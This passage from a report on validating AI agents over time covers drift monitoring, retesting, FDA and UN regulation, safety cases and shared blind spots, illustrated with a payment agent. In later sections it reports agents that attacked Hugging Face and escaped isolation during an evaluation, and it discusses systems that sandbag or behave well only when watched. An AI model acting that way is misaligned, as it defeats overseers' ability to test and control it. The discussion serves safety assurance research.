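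$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + x), \qquad x = \begin{cases}\ln(0.04/0.02)\approx 0.693 & \text{if the order fails}\\ \ln(0.96/0.98)\approx -0.021 & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

Each failure raises the score sharply, and each success lowers it a little. If the shop sets the alarm to go off at a score of 5, it will get a false alarm about once every 33,000 orders while the failure rate is 2%. If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm will go off after about 550 orders on average. A shop with 1,000 orders a day would have about one false alarm a month and would usually notice the rise within a day.

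The alarm doesn't show what caused it, and it may reflect ordinary variation. Misbehaviour in ChatGPT typically varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent, with the memory it had when it passed its tests, and regularly giving it a sample of live inputs. If the live agent skips the ledger check on 10% of the sampled orders and the copy on 2%, the live agent's memory is the likely cause. If both now skip it on 10%, the inputs or tools have probably changed. The copy must not send real charges, so the shop has to simulate some of the tools' replies, which is difficult.

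### Retesting, staged release and expiry

Some changes should lead to a retest even if no alarm has been raised. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever is affected by a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow. If an agent modifies itself, they would treat each modification it keeps as a new version. The memory experiments suggest also repeating a fixed set of questions each time the agent's memory grows by a certain amount. Richard and colleagues would require fresh approval if an agent's behaviour moved outside its normal range, even if its version number had not changed.

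A staged release limits the damage from a bad update and can make the comparison fairer. The shop could give the new agent a random 5% of orders and leave the rest to the old one. Both agents would face the same customers and the same network on the same days, which avoids the confusion in the Enron experiment. At 1,000 orders a day, the new agent would handle 897 orders in about 18 days. That may be too short for its memory to cause trouble, so a successful staged release is better evidence about the new model than about the same agent a year later.

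Evidence can also have an expiry date, after which the owner must renew it or withdraw the claim. Richard and colleagues recommend defined expiry conditions and a named person responsible for each. There is too little research to say how long evidence about a typical agent lasts, but the shop can calculate an expiry date from the harm it could tolerate. If the failure rate doubled from 2% to 4% the day after a test, a shop with 1,000 orders a day and no monitoring would have 20 extra failures a day, or 600 in 30 days. If it could accept only 200, its evidence should expire after ten days.

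### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to AI-enabled medical devices before they are made. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device's maker can include a plan for future changes in its application to sell the device. The plan should describe the changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

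A similar plan for the payment agent might allow the shop to install a newer model if it passes 897 test orders and a staged release. Letting the agent issue refunds would fall outside the plan and require a new review. With this plan, the shop avoids a full review of every routine update, but it has to choose the tests before it knows which result it wants.

Other countries may adopt the practice. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans. But a plan covers changes the maker intends, and an agent can drift without any. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that design changes trigger verification after release under the American quality rules, but the performance of generative AI may drift without a discrete modification.

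The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Lenz, the paper suggests periodic benchmarking, having clinicians review samples of output, and monitoring for declining performance. The law firm Katten adds that makers may also have to monitor the underlying model, which another company may control. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's page on the paper, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that there were more than 500. The rules for unplanned drift are therefore still under discussion, although approval of planned changes is established practice.

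### Does monitoring come too late?

Monitoring detects failures only after they happen. In the CUSUM example, about 22 orders would fail before the alarm, 11 more than at the old rate. The shop can refund those customers, but a hospital cannot reverse a fatal dose. Offering to monitor a system can also become an excuse for releasing it with too little testing.

Richard and colleagues reply that some evidence can be gathered only once an agent is in use. Laboratory tests cannot include the memory it will build up from next year's customers, or the habits staff will form after approving its requests for six months. They therefore think an agent's owners must keep reconsidering whether to use it. The FDA is considering a similar approach, in which it would accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested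 this before but has been reluctant to do it.

The reply is convincing about evidence but does not settle who should bear the risk while that evidence accumulates. Detecting problems before they have an effect can reduce the risk. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in their two invented settings, but judging by its published scores, only about half of its warnings were correct in one setting and 40% in the other. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every action with an outside effect through a separate checkpoint that the agent cannot disable.

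Such a checkpoint can also collect evidence without anyone being harmed. If the payment service rejects repeated idempotency keys, each rejection shows that the agent tried to charge a customer again. The shop can add these attempts to its running score and notice that the agent has started retrying more often, even though no customer has paid twice. The shop would still miss failures that the checkpoint doesn't recognise, such as a charge for the wrong amount under a new key.

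## What would a framework combining tests, simulation and models have to cover?

The shop needs a method other than its checkpoint to catch charges for the wrong amount. Every validation method has gaps like this, and researchers seldom combine methods to fill them. Mirto and colleagues labelled 262 papers by the kinds of evidence each contributed, such as benchmarks, monitors or simulation. Fifteen papers fitted none of the six kinds, and the other 247 received 318 labels in total, so at most 71 of the 262 papers (27%) contributed more than one kind.

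### What researchers have studied

Mirto and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026 on validating systems that act over several steps. One reviewer narrowed 4,767 records, plus 49 papers from other sources, to 262 and assigned each to the concern it mainly addressed.

| Main concern | Before 2025 | From 2025 | Total | Most common kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
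| Behaviour | 14 | 91 | 105 | Benchmarks (97 papers) |
| Safety | 11 | 50 | 61 | Benchmarks (38) |
| Groups of agents | 8 | 39 | 47 | Benchmarks (36) |
| Regulation | 13 | 22 | 35 | Assurance cases (20) |
| Validity over time | 7 | 7 | 14 | Assurance cases (8) |

As many papers on validity over time appeared in the last 15 months as in the previous six years, but work on behaviour has grown much faster. Only one of the 14 papers on validity over time tested a system in a closed loop with a real or simulated physical process. None of the 47 papers on groups of agents contributed an assurance case or a method for detecting drift once a system is in service.

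These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the work is. Nobody checked the papers that the first reviewer rejected. A second reviewer sorted the 262 independently and agreed on the main concern of 226 (86%), but put only 10 under validity over time, compared with the first reviewer's 14. Eight of those 14 came only from IEEE Xplore, an engineering database, where the search terms included "drift". Still, validity over time came last or tied for last in nearly every alternative count, so the gap is probably real even if its size is uncertain. The exception is when safety is split into two concerns and only papers from before 2025 are counted. Security against attacks then has fewer papers than validity over time (2 against 7). The six kinds of evidence don't include formal verification, so the study can't show how often researchers combine mathematical proofs with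 other methods.

### A four-part research programme

Mirto and colleagues propose four lines of research, which they present as their own interpretation and not as something the counts prove:

1. Write partial contracts that state what an agent must, may and must not do, in a form that software can turn into test oracles, monitors and claims for an assurance case.
2. Build generators that search for rare failures by changing the environment, the timing of events or the agent's memory, and that save each failure for replay.
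3. Link each change that a monitor can detect, such as a new format for a tool's replies, to a response, such as a retest or a return to an earlier version.
4. Give supervisors controls they can use under pressure, and keep records that let a reviewer reconstruct which evidence supported a claim and whether it was still valid when the agent acted.

A hypothetical hospital case shows how the four parts connect. An agent drafts medication advice from a blood test that is 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit is 60 minutes. Each component could still pass its own tests, because the records are well formed and the advice is fluent. Testers can use the limit to write a scenario with an outdated result. Once the system is in use, a monitor can check the age of every result and block advice based on an outdated one until a new one arrives. The hospital can then claim that all medication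 advice uses results no more than 60 minutes old, and it must renew the claim if the limit or the record format changes.

Deriving the tests, monitors and claims from one contract ensures that they concern the same requirement, but it also copies any mistake in the contract into all of them. If the shop's contract counts charges per order number, the tests, the monitor and the assurance case will all miss a duplicate charge when a retry uses a new order number.

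### What each method contributes

Tests, simulation, mathematical models and monitoring answer different questions about an agent. Each relies on an assumption that another method can check.

| Method | Question | Main assumption | Failures it misses | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Does the agent break a rule in a chosen situation? | The situation can occur and the oracle is right | Those in situations nobody listed | Incidents in service, and risky conditions identified by a model |
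| Simulation | How often will failures occur, and what will they lead to? | The simulated environment responds as the real one would | Those caused by something the simulator leaves out | Live logs and a sample of real trials |
| Mathematical models | What would happen under other conditions, or in the worst case? | The states and probabilities capture everything relevant | Those hidden inside a merged state | Runs of the actual agent under the predicted conditions |
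| Monitoring | What is the agent doing now? | The records are complete and someone can respond in time | Those that leave no trace in the records | Planted errors, and comparison with independent records |

Monitoring involves several jobs that Mirto and colleagues think developers should keep separate. Detecting unusual behaviour doesn't prove that the agent broke a rule. If the payment agent starts checking the ledger twice as often, it may be responding sensibly to a bad network. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so a shop that blocks a third charge still has to refund the second.

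Deciding whether to block an action is also different from estimating how often an agent goes wrong. In another of their invented cases, 2 of the last 25 recommendations an agent made in a factory are unsafe. The monitor should block each unsafe recommendation without waiting for more data. But 8% is a poor estimate of the agent's long-run rate of unsafe recommendations. Even if the 25 recommendations were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 25%.

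### From logs to tests and back

The shop can use the methods in sequence, starting with its logs. Suppose that 1.5% of its charge requests are slow to reach the ledger, and that these take $m$ minutes on average. After $w$ minutes without a confirmation, the agent checks the ledger and sends the charge again if it finds none. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, the probability that an order leads to a double charge is about

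$$P(\text{double charge}) = 0.015\,e^{-w/m}$$

With an average delay of one minute and a wait of five, this comes to 1 order in 10,000. In the same model, the rate rises to 55 in 10,000 if the network slows down and the average delay reaches five minutes, a risk that an overall average would hide.

The shop then creates that condition in a simulator and runs the real agent. Suppose the agent double-charges 91 customers in 10,000 instead of 55, because it cuts its wait to two and a half minutes when orders pile up. The model couldn't have predicted this because it assumed a constant wait. Simulation alone might have missed it too, since nobody would have had a reason to simulate a slow network.

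The shop can now turn the failure into a test. A request takes three minutes to reach the ledger while 100 other orders are waiting, and the agent passes if it doesn't resend the charge within five minutes. The test takes few enough resources to repeat whenever the shop changes the model or the prompt.

Live data can then correct all three methods. The exponential distribution implies that 0.7% of slow requests take more than five minutes at ordinary times. If the figure in the logs is 3%, the real rate of double charges is 4.5 in 10,000 rather than 1. The mathematical model then needs a distribution with more long delays, and the simulator should draw its delays from the logs. The shop also needs a test with a delay of more than five minutes. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly will fail that test, so the remedy is to make the payment service recognise repeated requests.

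The shop should also hide some of the simulated failures from the developers until the final check, so that they can't simply fit the agent to the saved tests.

### Shared blind spots

The model, the simulator and the tests in this example are all based on the same logs. If the logs leave out charges made by the shop's second agent, all three will omit them too. Their agreement would then be no evidence that such charges are harmless.

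Suppose two methods each miss 10% of failures. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same failures, in which case the second method adds nothing. The middle column below gives an intermediate case, in which every method misses the same 5% of failures and each independently misses 5.3% of the rest.

| Number of methods | Independent blind spots | Partly shared | Identical blind spots |
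|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% missed | 10% missed | 10% missed |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |

In the intermediate case, a third method catches only about 3 more failures per 1,000. The money would be better spent finding out what the invisible 5% have in common.

To learn how much the methods' blind spots overlap, the shop needs failures from another source, such as customers' complaints or faults planted by people who did not design the tests. Comparing the methods' findings is not enough. Suppose an agent has 100 possible failures and two methods each find 90. If their blind spots are independent, each method will find about nine failures that the other missed. But if both miss the same ten, their findings will be identical, just as they would be if the agent had only 90 possible failures.

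Using one language model for several jobs can create shared blind spots. A model that plays the customer, acts as the agent and grades the result may misunderstand a refund rule in the same way in all three roles. For a similar reason, Richard and colleagues recommend buying from more than one supplier. Fleets of agents built on one or two models could all fail together from the same cause, which testing a single system cannot reveal.

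Methods that use different records are less likely to fail together. For example, customers' bank statements can show a double charge that the agent's log and the shop's ledger both omit.

### The United Nations rules for automated driving

Regulators have combined evaluation methods most fully for self-driving cars. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved two sets of rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to show that a system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after release.

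*Automotive Industry Insights*, from the automotive standards body ASAM, explains that this "multi-pillar" method is meant to relate the results of different tests to one another. The manufacturer combines these results in a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a government approval authority reviews the safety case under one set of rules, and a designated assessor reviews it under the other.

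Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on how well reviewers judge the safety case.

The rules also address the fidelity of simulation by requiring virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. A late amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Such a requirement would have made the builders of the payment simulator document that it treated every slow request as a lost confirmation, provided they knew about this simplification.

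The two sets of rules have different legal status. The first is a Global Technical Regulation, established on 24 June 2026 with votes from the European Union and countries including China, Japan and the United States (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the full vote). It does not directly affect manufacturers until countries adopt it through their own procedures, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

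The second, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

It is therefore too early to know whether the combined method predicts safety on the road better than its parts do. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a regulatory framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

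The method may also be harder to apply to other agents. A car maker can declare the weather, road types and speeds its system is designed for, then sample scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues think a similar declaration could help with military systems, but warn that an adversary makes the range of conditions much harder to specify. The shop falls between these cases, since it can list its currencies and payment methods but not everything a customer might write.

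### The Agentic Living Lab

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework, the Agentic Living Lab, for agents that act on someone's behalf. Its unit of testing is the *service episode*, one complete piece of business that includes who authorised the agent, what it promised to others and what evidence remains.

Each test produces seven separate judgements, covering the outcome, the agent's authority, its commitments to others, its recovery from problems, the evidence, the work it caused for people and the value to those involved. These are not combined into a single score, so an unauthorised purchase remains visible even when the outcome is good.

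The framework also requires testers to disclose how they simulated people and surroundings. For a human role such as approving a purchase, they can use a real person, a recording of past decisions, a fixed set of rules or another AI agent. If the conclusions depend heavily on a simulated person, testers must justify the simulation with evidence from real people or show how the results change with a different simulation.

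Suppose a customer cancels an order while the charge is still in transit. Under this framework, the cancellation ends the agent's authority to send new charges, but the shop remains responsible for the one already sent. The episode cannot count as fulfilled until someone establishes whether that charge went through. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent marked the order as cancelled would record a success.

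The framework is untested. Wang and colleagues have released data formats, fixed examples and a small program that checks some of the rules, but they state that these do not validate the framework empirically. Nobody has run the experiments they designed for their travel and factory cases. The proposal is a useful list of things to record, but there is no evidence yet that recording them leads to better deployment decisions.

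### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has started to use safety cases for its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes them as evidence-based arguments for safety, and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review matters because a capable agent can cause harm inside the company that built it. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

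OpenAI sets these requirements itself, whereas a car maker's safety case has to satisfy an approval authority or a designated assessor. Either way, a safety case only organises existing evidence. If the tests and simulations behind it all miss the same problem, the safety case will miss it too, and a reviewer who sees only the finished document may not notice.

### Ten narrow claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the methods they reviewed cannot support a broad claim such as "this system will behave acceptably". They identify ten narrower claims that they think the methods could support as they mature. The table applies each claim to the payment agent.

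| Claim | What the shop would have to show |
|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and context | It charges orders below a set amount, in one currency, through one service |
| Testers can recognise a bad trajectory even if the result looks fine | They notice a retry without a ledger check, even when nobody pays twice |
| Something checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | The payment service rejects a repeated key |
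| Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | They can distinguish a failure rate of 4% from one of 2% |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay connects the skipped checks to a stored note |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the error, in time | Deleting a false note also removes the summaries based on it |
| Evidence about the parts has been re-established for the whole | The shop has tested both of its agents together |
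| Testers can observe the connections between agents | They can record and alter the messages the agents exchange |
| Testers can trace failures and follow how errors spread | They can follow a planted error from one agent to the final charge |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group | They notice if the agents adopt a practice that nobody assigned |

Support for these claims is uneven. The shop can establish the third almost completely, because the check is part of ordinary software that engineers can inspect. Correction is harder, since an agent may act on a copy of a false note before the deletion reaches it. For emergent behaviour, researchers have proposed measures of how stable a group of agents is, but nobody has validated the thresholds that would trigger an alarm. Many of the other methods are also new and have not been validated under military conditions.

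Ten narrow claims about an agent are not enough to establish a broad one. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% if the errors are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Even if all ten are right, the agent might fail in a way that none of them covers.

The list also leaves out whether people can supervise the system effectively, which Richard and colleagues consider the largest gap. Answering that requires experiments with human operators, which their review did not cover. They argue that until there are criteria for good supervision, a promise of human oversight shows only that an operator is present.

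### What would justify deployment?

Richard and colleagues would accept a case built from narrow claims if it stated the remaining uncertainty and someone took responsibility for it. The decision could be revisited while the system was in use. They do not set an acceptable level of uncertainty, because that depends on how urgently the system is needed and what it costs. They leave that decision to whoever authorises the system's use.

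Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more pessimistic about systems that could cause a catastrophe. They argue that an evaluation can prove that a system has an ability, but can't prove that it doesn't. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

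For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think this problem is solvable in principle. Evaluators would have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and the developer would have to keep attackers from stealing the model. Autonomous systems are harder to evaluate, because a system might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, or deliberately perform badly in a test. Testers can find some problems by tempting a system to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching, but a system that behaves well may have recognised the test.

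Tests, simulation, monitoring and a Markov chain fitted to recorded runs all rely on observed behaviour, so they can miss the same failures. In the extreme case, a system that behaved well whenever it might be observed could pass all four, and using all four would be little better than using one. A proof that the payment service never charges the same key twice holds whatever the agent is trying to do. But it holds only if the agent cannot bypass the service, and the agents in the July attack escaped their supposed isolation.

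Another standard, suggested by OpenAI's deployment simulation, is whether a method's forecasts come true. A developer would publish a forecast before each release, compare it with the real rate afterwards, and rely on the method more as its record of accurate forecasts grew. Nobody would need to understand the model's internal mechanisms. The results so far are mixed, and even 20 accurate forecasts out of 20 would be compatible, by the calculation for clean test runs, with a method that goes wrong one time in seven. A record built on small updates also provides little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

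The table below applies the three standards to two kinds of agent. Most entries are inferences from the arguments, since none of the researchers discusses a payment agent.

| Standard | Payment agent with a limited role | Highly capable autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Richard and colleagues | Deploy if evidence supports each narrow claim and someone owns the remaining risk | Rely only on the claims that evidence supports, and make no general claim of safety |
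| Barnett and Thiergart | Their argument about catastrophic risk hardly applies | Do not rely mainly on evaluations, however many there are |
| Record of forecasts | Deploy if forecasts for similar updates have been accurate and the new one is acceptable | A record from less capable models is not enough |

All three standards could allow the shop to deploy its agent, because the worst likely result is a refund and the payment service can limit any damage from bad behaviour. The standards differ when nothing outside the agent can limit the harm. Richard and colleagues would then look for a smaller role in which the harm can be limited from outside. Barnett and Thiergart would want evidence of how the system would tend to behave in situations nobody has tested, and they know of no method, even in theory, that could provide it.
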